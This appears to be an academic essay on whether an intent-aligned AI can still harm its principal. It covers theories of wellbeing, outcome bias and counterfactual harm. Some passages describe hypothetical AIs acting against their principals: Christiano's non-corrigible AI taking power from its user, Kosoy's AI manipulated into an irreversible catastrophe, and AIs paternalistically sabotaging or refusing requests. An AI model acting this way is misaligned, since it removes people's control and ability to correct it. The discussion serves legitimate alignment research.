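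The unspoken wish not to be harmed gives an assistant much less guidance than a Ulysses contract does. The woman in the restaurant case never said which of her requests the assistant should ignore, or when. Nothing suggests that she was less competent than usual when she confirmed the sale. And if loyalty to her brother is among her deepest values, selling the house may express them better than keeping it would. A Ulysses contract's authority depends on facts about the person who made it, so anyone who claims the same authority for the unspoken wish must show that similar facts hold in her case.

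### If the standing wish always wins

The defender could avoid all this by stipulating that the wish not to be made worse off outranks every other wish. An intent-aligned AI would then be one that tries never to make its principal worse off, and the sufficiency claim, as far as it concerns harm to the principal, would come to this:

*An AI that tries never to make its principal worse off, and succeeds at what it tries, never makes its principal worse off.*

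This is true but uninformative, because no case could count against it. It also no longer mentions what the principal wants. By this standard, an assistant that books the kidney donor's operation is misaligned if her sacrifice leaves her worse off, while one that deliberately loses the paperwork may be perfectly aligned. Most people would call losing the paperwork paternalism, and the donor would certainly not say the assistant was trying to do what she wanted.

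A defender might answer that a claim can be true by definition and still be useful, as Hubinger's version arguably is. But Hubinger's definition refers explicitly to what we would judge bad, whereas the argument from the standing wish was meant to show that an AI that tries to do what people *want*, and is good at it, would already protect them. If the standing wish always overrides particular requests, a developer must first work out what is good for people and then train the AI to put that ahead of what they ask for. The sufficiency claim implied that nobody would have to do this kind of extra work.

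Always giving priority to the present request has the opposite problem, because the assistant would then order the cigarettes and the sports car. A more promising approach is to let the principal decide, so that the assistant follows whichever wish she would want it to follow if it pointed out the conflict. This keeps the definition tied to what she wants, and it explains why the assistant should not order the cigarettes without mentioning the conflict.

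### Shah and Kosoy on corrigibility

Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy argued over a version of this test in the comments on Christiano's post. Kosoy had described an AI, Alpha, that sincerely tries to serve its user. A hostile superintelligence, Beta, exploits Alpha's uncertainty about what world it is in, leading Alpha to take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation run by Beta. Alpha acts on that hypothesis and does something irreversible and catastrophic for the real user. Kosoy's point was that a well-intentioned mistake can take the form of a sophisticated plan.

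Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but thought it would be quite surprising, especially if developers specifically aimed to train corrigible systems, which let their principals correct or stop them. Shah said that if Alpha could predict that the user would tell it not to take the irreversible action, Alpha was at least not corrigible, and it would be rather hard to argue that it was intent aligned.

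Kosoy gave two reasons why the test might not catch the problem. Alpha might be unable to predict the refusal, because in the simulated world the user would confirm the action. Or the real user might confirm it, because someone was manipulating the user and the simulation hypothesis had disrupted Alpha's defences against manipulation. She also thought Shah had conceded her main point by appealing to corrigibility, since intent alignment is not sufficient if an AI must be corrigible as well. She was not sure what this extra condition meant.

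Her example is exotic, but more ordinary ones have the same structure. A fraudster spends six weeks persuading a retired man that a fake investment platform is genuine, and tells him that his assistant will probably raise a false alarm. The assistant does warn him, but he has been expecting it, and he says yes to the transfer even though he very much wishes not to lose his savings. This can also happen without manipulation. The man who had his loft insulated would also have said yes, because he and his assistant shared a false belief.

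Corrigibility is a further condition only if it doesn't follow from intent alignment, and Christiano has given an example in which it doesn't. An AI that effectively pursues a person's long-term values might take power away from that person in the short term, to expand faster or to keep them safer. He called such an AI aligned but not corrigible. His intuition then was that corrigibility implies alignment but not the reverse. He later said that neither implies the other.

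The defender could try to connect the two through another standing wish that most people have, to stay informed about and in control of what is done in their name. This wish is easier to rely on than the wish not to be harmed. The kidney donor probably has it, because she wants to be able to call off the operation even that morning, and the assistant can respect it without a theory of what is good for her. But some people lack this wish too. Someone who makes a Ulysses contract asks others *not* to let him stop them later. When J.S. refused the experimental drug, an AI that always let its principal stop it would have done what the lawyers did.

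Corrigibility would not have protected the woman in the restaurant case either. Her assistant told her what it was about to do, asked whether she was sure, and would have stopped if she had said no. Even if Kosoy is right that corrigibility is an extra condition, this case seems to show that an assistant can meet it and still leave its principal worse off.

Shah agreed that intent alignment leaves some failures uncovered, and said that Christiano's post had been explicit about this. But he claimed that it covers a large share of the likely failures and seems especially tractable. He compared two machines for telling whether 21 coin flips produced more heads than tails. One is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreading each flip. The other is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being ready in time. The first gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Betting on the second gives the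 right answer 75% of the time, if one guesses whenever it isn't ready. This is a good reason to work on intent alignment first, but Shah was treating the sufficiency claim as a rule of thumb with exceptions, whereas Hubinger stated it as a logical implication.

### What the principal would say if asked

As with the wedding hall, whether the principal would object depends on what the assistant includes in its question. The woman in the restaurant example said yes to "Are you sure?" but would almost certainly have said no to "The restaurant will close in fourteen months and you will lose everything. Shall I still sell?"

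Nobody could have asked her the second question, because nobody knew that the restaurant would close. If the question can include facts that nobody knew, nearly everyone would object to nearly every harm, and "intent aligned" again comes close to meaning "never harms". The test is informative only if the question includes just what the AI knows or could reasonably find out.

The AI must also recognise when an objection is likely. Dai pointed out that what counts as irreversible depends on people's values, which is a difficulty for proposals that an AI should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understands those values. The woman could later buy another house of the same size in the same street. But if this one mattered to her because her children grew up in it, the sale is irreversible, and an assistant could easily miss that.

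With those limits, the argument from the standing wish works for some cases. An assistant that expects its principal to object, and goes ahead without asking, is not trying to do what the principal wants. The argument covers the cigarettes ordered in silence, and would cover the wedding hall if the assistant had noticed the date and said nothing. It does not cover the man who trusts the fraudster and would say yes to any question his assistant could think of, or the woman who has read the restaurant's accounts and still wants to help her brother.

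## What makes a person worse off: theories of wellbeing

Suppose the woman in the restaurant case reads the accounts, sees that the business will probably fail and sells her house anyway to help her brother. Once the restaurant closes, she seems plainly worse off, even though she got what she most wanted. Some philosophers think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If they are right, an AI might be unable to make its principal worse off by competently doing what the principal wants. So whether the sufficiency claim has counterexamples depends on what wellbeing is.

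Roger Crisp's *Well-Being* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains wellbeing as what is ultimately good *for* a person. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but it is not good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is also good for the giver is a separate question. A life can therefore be disappointing in several ways without going badly for the person living it.

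Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, sorted theories of wellbeing into hedonistic theories, desire-fulfilment theories and objective list theories. Desire theorists disagree about whether to count the desires people actually have or the ones they would have if they were better informed, which makes four theories in all:

- Hedonism: a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain.
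- Actual-desire theory: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they in fact want.
- Informed-desire theory: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error.
- Objective-list theory: certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, and others are bad for people in the same way.

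### Hedonism

People want many things besides pleasure, so a hedonist can easily accept that someone got what he wanted and is worse off. Parfit mentions Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkilling drugs because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Euphoria is more pleasant than torment, so if only pleasant feelings count, whoever respected Freud's refusal left him worse off.

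Parfit also describes Preference-Hedonism, which avoids this verdict. It holds that the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers, so Freud was better off with the experience he preferred. But it also counts only experiences. Suppose a man strongly wants other people not to deceive him, but they deceive him so well that he never finds out. His experiences are the same as if they had been honest, so a Preference-Hedonist has to say that the deception did him no harm.

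Robert Nozick's experience machine raises the same difficulty. The machine would give someone whatever experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, and they would not know that none of it was real. If an AI plugged a man in for life at his request and the machine worked as promised, a hedonist would say the AI had done him a great favour. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. Crisp warns against using this example to reject hedonism quickly, because hedonists can reply that our distrust of the machine comes from habits of thought that usually bring us more pleasure.

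### Actual desires and the polluted river

The actual-desire theory ties wellbeing directly to what people want, so it looks like the best hope for someone who wants to deny that faithful, competent service can leave a person worse off. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Chris Heathwood, 2005) sets out the theory's simplest form in three claims. First, getting something they want is good in itself for a person, and failing to get it is bad in itself for them. Second, how good or bad it is depends on how strong the desire is. Third, the wellbeing in a life is the sum of these gains and losses.

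The sum includes only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. If someone wants to turn on the CD player only because she wants to hear the Pixies, only her desire to hear the Pixies counts. A person must also still want the thing when they get it. If a man orders a gadget after seeing a late-night advertisement but no longer wants it when it arrives, getting it doesn't make him better off.

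Critics object that people often want things that are bad for them. In one example, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Heathwood replies that quenching his thirst is good for him in itself, and that drinking is bad for him only because the resulting illness will frustrate other desires that outweigh his thirst.

Suppose the man sends a robot to fetch the water, and neither of them knows about the pollution. The strengths below are invented, but they show how the sum works:

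| Desire | If the robot fetches the water | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| To quench his thirst now | +6 | −6 |
| For the nausea to stop | −12 | 0 (no nausea) |
| To go to a concert the next day | −4 | +4 |
| Total | −10 | −2 |

An hour after he drinks, only the first row applies so far, and he is 12 points better off than he would have been without the water. By the end of the next day, he is 8 points worse off. Heathwood concludes that cases like this support the theory, because the theory's verdict matches everyone else's.

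This makes the actual-desire theory much less helpful to a defender of the sufficiency claim than it first appeared. An AI can do what its principal wants now and still lower the lifetime total, because that total includes everything else the principal wants, now and later. Only an AI that always picked the action with the highest total could never lower it, and such an AI would often have to refuse what its principal asked for.

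Heathwood's theory also settles the pension case for those who accept it. The man who stopped his contributions at 25 to lease a better car had no false beliefs, so it was hard to say whether he had made a mistake. On this theory, his desires at 67 count as much as equally strong desires at 25. If losing the pension frustrates enough of his later desires, he is worse off, however little he cared about them when he gave the order.

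In the wedding case, by contrast, the father wanted the hall on 12 June only because he thought his daughter was getting married that day. That desire is not basic, so getting the hall adds nothing to his total. *Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, adds that most desires that rest on a false belief are conditional on that belief. The father wanted the hall on 12 June if that was the day of the wedding. It wasn't, so one can reasonably deny that he got what he wanted. The man at the river did get what he wanted, which was to quench his thirst.

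Some people even want to be badly off. In another of Heathwood's examples, a man who feels guilty about past crimes punishes himself by taking a dull and exhausting job, which makes him miserable. He is a clear exception to the claim that every principal wishes not to be made worse off. Heathwood says the man gains something by getting his wish, but that his daily frustrations must outweigh this gain, or he would not be badly off.

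This is impossible for some combinations of desires. Suppose two of the man's other desires, each of strength 3, go unmet and contribute −6 to his total. He also wants, with strength 10, to have a total below zero. If his total is below zero, this desire is satisfied, which adds 10 and raises the total to +4. But at +4 the desire is not satisfied. Heathwood argues that the problem isn't specific to desire theories, because a similar paradox arises on any theory of wellbeing for a man whose only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied.

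### Parfit's addictive drug

Heathwood sets aside one case that seems much harder for a theory that adds up satisfied desires. In Parfit's example, he injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful. Parfit gives you all the drug you will ever need, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

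Most people would rather not become addicted to a drug, even with a guaranteed supply. But this preference may be fairly mild, since the only real drawback is having to carry the drug around. Suppose your craving each morning has a strength of 8 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2 each day. Satisfying the craving adds 8 and frustrating the wish subtracts 2, a net gain of 6 points a day, or 2,190 a year. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction in Parfit's example makes you much better off. An AI that tried to maximise this sum would have a reason to get its principal addicted.

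Parfit finds this conclusion implausible and considers leaving out desires that a person would prefer not to have. That would exclude the cravings, but it would also exclude the very strong desire of someone in great pain not to be in pain, because that person would prefer not to have this desire. The theory would then wrongly imply that great pain can't be bad for anyone.

His own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The wish not to be an addict is global, while the desire for this morning's injection is local. Someone who prefers a life without the morning desires has already taken them into account, so there is no need to count them again. On this view, a person who gets every injection they want is worse off than if they had never become addicted.

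Addition also implies that a life barely worth living, if long enough, is better than fifty wonderful years. If a wonderful day adds 500 points and a day barely worth living adds 1, the longer life has the higher total after 25,000 years. Parfit doesn't believe the longer life would be better, and he expects that he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

Whether the AI left you worse off depends on which of its actions we are judging. Once you are addicted, the AI that brings this morning's dose spares you severe pain, so you are hardly worse off for getting it. Any harm came from the AI giving you the first injection. If you had asked for that injection without knowing the drug was addictive, you would have got what you wanted and, on Parfit's view, been worse off for it.

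### Self-sacrifice

Global preferences create a different problem when someone knowingly prefers a life that is worse for them. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, objected to philosophers who equated a person's interest with what that person most wants to do, all things considered. On their view, he argued, no one could ever sacrifice themselves. The argument runs roughly as follows:

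1. Whoever acts voluntarily does what they most want to do.
2. If what an informed person most wants is what is best for them, then whoever acts voluntarily and with full information does what is best for them.
3. An act is a sacrifice only if it is not the best one for the person who does it.

If the best life for a person is the one they prefer with full information, then no one who acts voluntarily and with full information can sacrifice their own wellbeing. Overvold described a father who wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons finish their education and lead happy lives. The theory implies that the father did what was best for himself, which is very hard to believe because he gave up the rest of his life for his children.

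The same assumption would protect the sufficiency claim from many counterexamples. The kidney donor from the previous section knows what the operation involves and prefers to have it. If her informed preference determines what is best for her, an AI that books the operation cannot make her worse off. Anyone who defends the claim this way must also accept that she made no sacrifice on balance by donating.

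Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, argues that desire theorists can avoid Overvold's conclusion. On his view, they should add up how well each possible life satisfies the desires the father would have during it, rather than ask which life he prefers. The short life satisfies one very strong desire, that his sons go to college. In the longer life he feels guilty for a time, then recovers and gets much of what he wants for decades. The longer life can easily have the higher total, even though he prefers the shorter one. Heathwood can therefore agree that the father made a sacrifice, but must give up the idea that people's informed choices always serve their own interests.

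A generous act need not be a sacrifice. Heathwood imagines Alice, who badly wants to go dancing on Friday night but decides to help at a soup kitchen. Whether this leaves her worse off depends on what she would have wanted if she had gone to the disco. She is worse off for volunteering if she would have forgotten about the soup kitchen and loved every song, but probably not if she would have spent the whole evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen. An assistant that books her shift cannot tell which is true from her request alone.

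### Desires about other people's lives

So far, every desire has counted towards the person's wellbeing, whatever it is about. Parfit challenges this with a case in which he meets a stranger who is believed to have a fatal disease, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never hears that the stranger is later cured. If every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it, the cure made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Heathwood defends the simple theory against other objections, but thinks that objections of this kind probably do refute it.

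Parfit's alternative, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life, though it is sometimes hard to tell which desires those are. On this theory, an exile who wants his children to do well is no worse off if an avalanche kills one of them and he never learns of it. But if he wanted to be a successful parent, and their lives go badly because of how he raised them, his own life has failed in a way he cared about. Parfit thinks a Success Theorist should say this makes him worse off even if he never finds out.

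Overvold also proposed counting only desires that involve the person who has them. Heathwood objects that this leaves out too much. If his strongest desire tonight is for his team to win, and it wins, then surely something has gone well for him. Jacob Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, suggests asking for whose sake the person has the desire. A mother can want her child to win the same award for the child's sake or for her own.

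Whether an AI has left someone worse off can depend on which of their desires count toward wellbeing. Suppose a man asks his AI assistant to send 5,000 dollars to pay for a stranger's treatment. The stranger recovers, but the man never hears about it. The recovery may benefit him more than the money would have if all his desires count, but if only desires about his own life count, it adds nothing and he is worse off for having spent the money. A theory that excludes more desires therefore allows more cases in which an AI gives someone what they want and leaves them worse off.

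### Informed desires

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the kind of case that leads people to theories of wellbeing based on informed desires. A woman longs to marry her school sweetheart, not knowing that they are badly matched and that the marriage would fail. What she would want if she knew this seems a better guide to her good than what she wants now. Crisp's example is a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood and has no idea what it would be like to be a cook or a gardener. He chooses to remain a monk, but he might be better off outside the monastery.

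What people would want for themselves if they were better informed is not always good for them as they are. A woman who already knew how a detective novel ends might not want to read it, but she could still want her less informed self to enjoy it. Peter Railton's version of the theory allows for this by defining a person's good as what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Norlin (1995), in a review, calls this fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor".

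Crisp describes a limit on what such an adviser can establish. Suppose a man has no desire to go to the opera but would want to go if he knew more about it. Giving him a ticket satisfies none of his desires. If the ticket still benefits him, even though he never comes to want it, then something other than getting what he wants must be good for him. Crisp says that anyone who accepts this has adopted an objective-list theory and is using informed desires only to find out what belongs on the list.

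It is also doubtful that a fully informed self is possible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) calls the whole approach unworkable because no single viewpoint can take in all the lives a person might lead. Rosati (1995) raises the same objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. To compare those lives fairly, the adviser would have to know what each one is like for the person living it, and keep all of this in mind at once.

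Consider a woman deciding whether to stay in the village where she was born or move to a large city. Someone who never leaves the village has nothing to compare it with, and that is part of what life there is like for her. An adviser who remembers living in the city cannot experience the village in that way. The city may also seem overwhelming to the adviser if she tries it after the village, or the village dull if she tries it after the city. Making her forget each life before she tries the next would remove that effect, but she would still have to remember them all at the end, and her temperament could then affect how she ranks them. A cautious person and a reckless one could have the same memories and rank the lives differently.

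Rosati also objects that, even if such an adviser could exist, it is unclear why her preferences should have any authority over the woman. The adviser remembers thousands of lives, and those memories may have left her bored by things the woman loves. Rosati holds that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes another side of this objection. A full-information theory identifies a person with her current motives, but she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Suppose a timid woman badly wants to become brave. If her informed self is just as timid, it may advise her to avoid every risk, and she can reasonably reject that advice. Beaulieu replies that her ideal of bravery is itself one of her motives, so an informed self that took it into account could give better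 advice. This answers part of the objection but leaves open how much weight the ideal should have against her fear.

Murphy (1999) points out that desire theorists could escape these problems by dropping the requirement of full information and counting only actual desires. Heathwood's version makes this easier. If someone goes cycling because he doesn't know that it is about to rain, his strong desire to be indoors once he is soaked already counts against the trip, so the theory doesn't need an ideal adviser. But it then has to add up actual desires again, and that sum made the drug look like a benefit.

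### Goods that people may not want

On an objective-list theory, someone can get everything they want and still be badly off, because lacking certain good things can make them worse off even if they don't want those things. Parfit's examples of things that might be good for people include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. Things that might be bad for them include being deceived or manipulated, and losing their liberty or dignity.

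John Rawls imagined a man whose only wish is to count blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could produce important results in applied mathematics but prefers to count grass. Suppose he asks an AI to measure out lawns and turn away all offers of other work. The AI does this well, and he is content. An objective-list theorist can say that he is much worse off than he could have been. On the informed-desire theory he is not worse off, because he knows all the facts and still wants to count grass.

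Heathwood thinks the grass-counter's life lacks excellence but not wellbeing, and that refusing to let him count grass could well harm him. Crisp calls the case "bedrock" because some people will continue to believe that an informed, mentally healthy grass-counter has found the best life for himself, and others will not.

Parfit ends by suggesting that what is good for people may be doing worthwhile things that they strongly want to do. This theory might combine the attractions of the others. The grass-counter strongly wants to count grass, but counting it isn't worthwhile. Forcing him to do mathematics instead might leave him no better off, because he wouldn't want to do it. To benefit him, an AI would first have to get him to care about mathematics, which he didn't ask it to do.

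Objective-list theorists need not approve of forcing people to pursue the goods on the list. Crisp notes that they can include autonomy among those goods, and that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself settle how anyone may treat them. An objective-list theorist can therefore think that the grass-counter is wasting his life and that the AI should let him continue.

### Four cases compared

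The table below shows whether each theory implies that each of four people who get what they want can be worse off as a result. It uses Heathwood's sum for the actual-desire theory, and for the informed-desire theory it assumes that the best life is the one the person would prefer with full information.

| Case | Hedonism | Actual desires | Informed desires | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
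| False belief: the man drinks from the polluted river | Yes, if the illness is worse than the thirst | Yes, because illness frustrates stronger desires | Yes, because he would not want to drink if he knew | Yes, if health or freedom from pain is on the list |
| Addiction: someone unwittingly asks for Parfit's drug and then gets every dose | Barely, through regret and inconvenience | No, because the daily cravings outweigh the wish not to be an addict | Yes, because they would prefer not to become addicted | Yes, if independence is on the list |
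| Self-sacrifice: Overvold's father dies to pay for college | Yes, because he loses decades of mostly pleasant life | Yes, because the longer life satisfies more desires | No, because he prefers the shorter life with full information | Yes, unless what he does for his sons outweighs the years he loses |
| Wasted talents: the mathematician counts grass | Only if he would have enjoyed mathematics more | Only if mathematics would have satisfied more or stronger desires | No, because he knows the facts and prefers grass | Yes, if achievement is on the list |

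Each theory allows at least one case in which a person gets what they want and is worse off, so we cannot defend the sufficiency claim just by choosing a theory of wellbeing. The four theories agree most clearly about the case of false belief, where a more competent AI would often have warned the principal. When the principal already knows everything relevant, as the father and the grass-counter do, a warning would tell them nothing new, and whether they are harmed at all depends on which theory is true.

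The restaurant case belongs partly to both groups. The woman who read the accounts knew that the restaurant would probably fail, but she did not know that it would. On the informed-desire theory, she is worse off if she sold the house because she hoped the restaurant would succeed, but not if she would have sold it out of loyalty to her brother even if she had known it would fail.

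## Risky and irreversible choices judged before and after the outcome

The woman who read the restaurant's accounts and sold her house anyway was taking a gamble. Nobody can put exact odds on a restaurant, so a simpler gamble makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 100, in whatever units measure wellbeing. On average it is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = +8

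so a person who understands the odds can sensibly ask her AI to place it. Now suppose that a million people ask, each for a separate bet, and the AI does what they want. About 900,000 of them gain 20, and about 100,000 lose 100.

None of the losers had a false belief that a more competent AI could have corrected. A warning would only have told them the odds, which they already knew. Yet each is worse off than if the AI had not placed the bet, so faithful and competent service can leave a principal worse off.

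The sufficiency claim instead concerns whether the AI takes actions that we would judge bad, and Hubinger's definition does not specify when we judge them. The AI did the same thing a million times. Every decision was good ex ante, judged by what anyone could know before the outcome, but 100,000 were bad ex post, judged by the outcome.

The bet is therefore a counterexample on the ex post reading but not on the ex ante one. An AI could meet the ex post standard only by seeing the future or refusing every such request, and refusing would leave the million principals about 8 million units worse off in total.

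### The case for judging before the outcome

A decision can only draw on information that exists when someone makes it. The psychologist Jonathan Baron and the decision scientist John Hershey point out that using the outcome to decide would take clairvoyance. Their 1988 paper, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, reports five experiments on whether people judge decisions separately from their results.

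In Baron and Hershey's first study, 20 students read 15 short medical cases and rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven had also given higher ratings when the outcome was good.

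The third experiment used bets decided by a fair roulette wheel, which made it much less likely that students would suspect the decision-maker of knowing more than the case described, as they may have suspected of the physician. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, people rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. The result of the bet affected ratings even when he didn't take it. His decision to take the certain $200 was rated 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

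The fifth experiment comes closest to the position of someone with an AI assistant. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing card decks for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them 20 dollars. One deck was half red, and the other, the "mystery deck", had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red card. Of the 29 people who read that the student won on both draws, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student lost on both draws, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. They trusted the student more for winning, even though the student who lost had made the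 better decision.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), a much larger replication, found the same bias. Each of its 692 online participants saw one version of the bypass case. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. In every group, the average answer to whether the outcome *should* count was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the "we" in "actions we would judge bad" means ordinary people, their judgment will depend partly on the outcome, and most of them will consider that appropriate.

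They are sometimes right. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is useful evidence when we do not know what the decision maker knew, which is our usual position with an AI. Suppose we think an assistant is equally likely to be careful, placing bets that lose 10% of the time, or careless, placing bets that lose 30% of the time. After a single loss, the chance that it is careless rises from 50% to

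0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

If the AI claimed a 10% risk of loss on each of a million people's bets and 130,000 of them lost, its estimate was almost certainly wrong. Anyone who judges an AI ex ante therefore needs to check its probabilities against outcomes. But if the probabilities were right, losing one bet does not show that placing it was a mistake.

### The case for counting the people who lose

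The ex post view starts from the 100,000 people who have each lost 100. The bet's average value of +8 does not compensate them, because nobody received 8. That figure averages some people's gains with other people's losses.

Thinking about the losers can also change what the AI ought to do beforehand. If the stakes are money, it could offer its principals a pool in which every winner pays 12 and every loser receives 108. The payments balance, and everyone ends up with a gain of about 8. Most people would prefer this to a 10% risk of losing 100. An AI that could have arranged the pool but did not think of it has therefore served them less well than it could have.

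A pool can't bring back a patient who died in surgery. It also fails if all the bets depend on the same event, such as a stock market crash. There is then a 10% chance that all million people lose at once, with no winners to pay them. Each person's odds are unchanged, so an AI that considers its principals one at a time would not notice the difference.

A good average outcome is not enough to dismiss the losers' complaint, even before we ask whether they gave it up by agreeing to the risk. This doesn't mean every losing bet was wrong to place.

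### Worse off compared with what

The most widely accepted account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. The definition of "worse off" used so far relies on the same comparison, which has a well-known problem called preemption. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the account implies that Alice did not harm him.

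The simple comparison would excuse AI assistants far too easily. If the restaurant assistant had refused to sell the house, the woman could have called an estate agent or used a rival company's assistant, and the house would have sold in the same month. By that comparison, her assistant did not make her worse off, and neither would any other assistant whose principal could easily get the same service elsewhere.

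Some philosophers have concluded that the notion of harm is hopeless. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Ben Bradley's description of it as "a Frankensteinian jumble", then tries to rescue it with a formal theory of causation. The paper defines an event as harming someone if it causes their utility to be lower than some default level. Its theory of causation handles preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome, by holding some facts fixed while hypothetically changing others.

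Richens and colleagues also hold facts fixed, but they let the person asking about harm choose which ones. In reality Eve did not steal the clubs. If we keep that fact and remove only Alice's theft, Bob still has the clubs, so Alice harmed him directly. Likewise, if we keep the fact that nobody else sold the house and remove only the assistant's sale, the woman still owns the house.

However, holding facts fixed sometimes gives the wrong answer. In another pair of cases, Alice first steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the second case, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. The causal structure is identical, but the theft seems to harm Bob while the shooting arguably does not. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm differs from total harm and that we have to say which we mean. Suppose the restaurant assistant went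 ahead with the sale only because the woman would otherwise have used a dishonest agent who would have sold the house for half its value. The sale directly harmed her but left her better off overall.

Judging whether the AI caused harm also requires deciding what it should have done instead. Alice doesn't harm Bob by not giving him golf clubs, unless she works in a shop and he has already paid for them. Richens and colleagues therefore compare each action with a "default action", which they leave to the person judging the harm to choose. If the default in the million bets is to place no bet, the AI harms the 100,000 losers by placing them. If the default is to do what an informed principal asks, refusing harms the 900,000 who would have won.

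### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure that an AI could use when it decides what to do. The expected harm of an action is the average value of

max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

The maximum keeps good luck in one case from cancelling harm in another. Expected benefit has the same definition, with the two utilities swapped. An action's advantage over the default then equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, which for the bet is 18 − 10 = 8.

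Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who survive but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

An AI that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either treatment. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour the first, because it never kills anyone who would have lived. To give an AI the same preference, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility, where λ measures how averse the AI is to causing harm. The bet is then worth 8 − 10λ, so the AI refuses it if λ is above 0.8. The AI still judges the bet before the outcome is known, but it gives extra weight to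 the people who will lose.

They also prove that ordinary objectives cannot reliably achieve this. Call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose no action is preferable for the user regardless of its outcome. Then for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent pursuing that objective can choose one action even though another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. This holds even if the agent is retrained after the change. For example, a developer could penalise deaths from treatment 2 more heavily, but this would backfire if the treatments changed so that treatment 1 killed people instead.

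The result applies even to an agent that maximises the user's own utility, but it shows only that a harmful change exists, not how likely one is.

Richens and colleagues use the example of an investment assistant to show how a seemingly cautious objective can go wrong. Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects to get back 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Her assistant can multiply her stake by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds 10 dollars for certain, or cancel the investment and return her 80 dollars. An assistant that maximises her average return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of 100 dollars becomes a loss of 2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the 10-dollar trade, however strong the penalty. With a large enough penalty, it cancels the investment, because it treats market swings as though it had caused them. An assistant that penalises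 only the harm it causes never lowers her expected return. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the drug's effect.

Several statisticians think this approach is a mistake. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the use of such comparisons in choosing treatments "dangerously misguided". One problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. A trial of treatment 2 would show that 80% of patients live with it and 50% live without it. From those figures alone, anywhere from 0% to 20% of all patients could be ones who would die with the treatment but live without it.

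*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) sets out an alternative, "interventionist" definition of harm that avoids this problem. Under this definition, a treatment harms a patient if, given everything relevant we know about the patient, the expected result is worse with the treatment than without it. Neither treatment for the disease is harmful by this standard.

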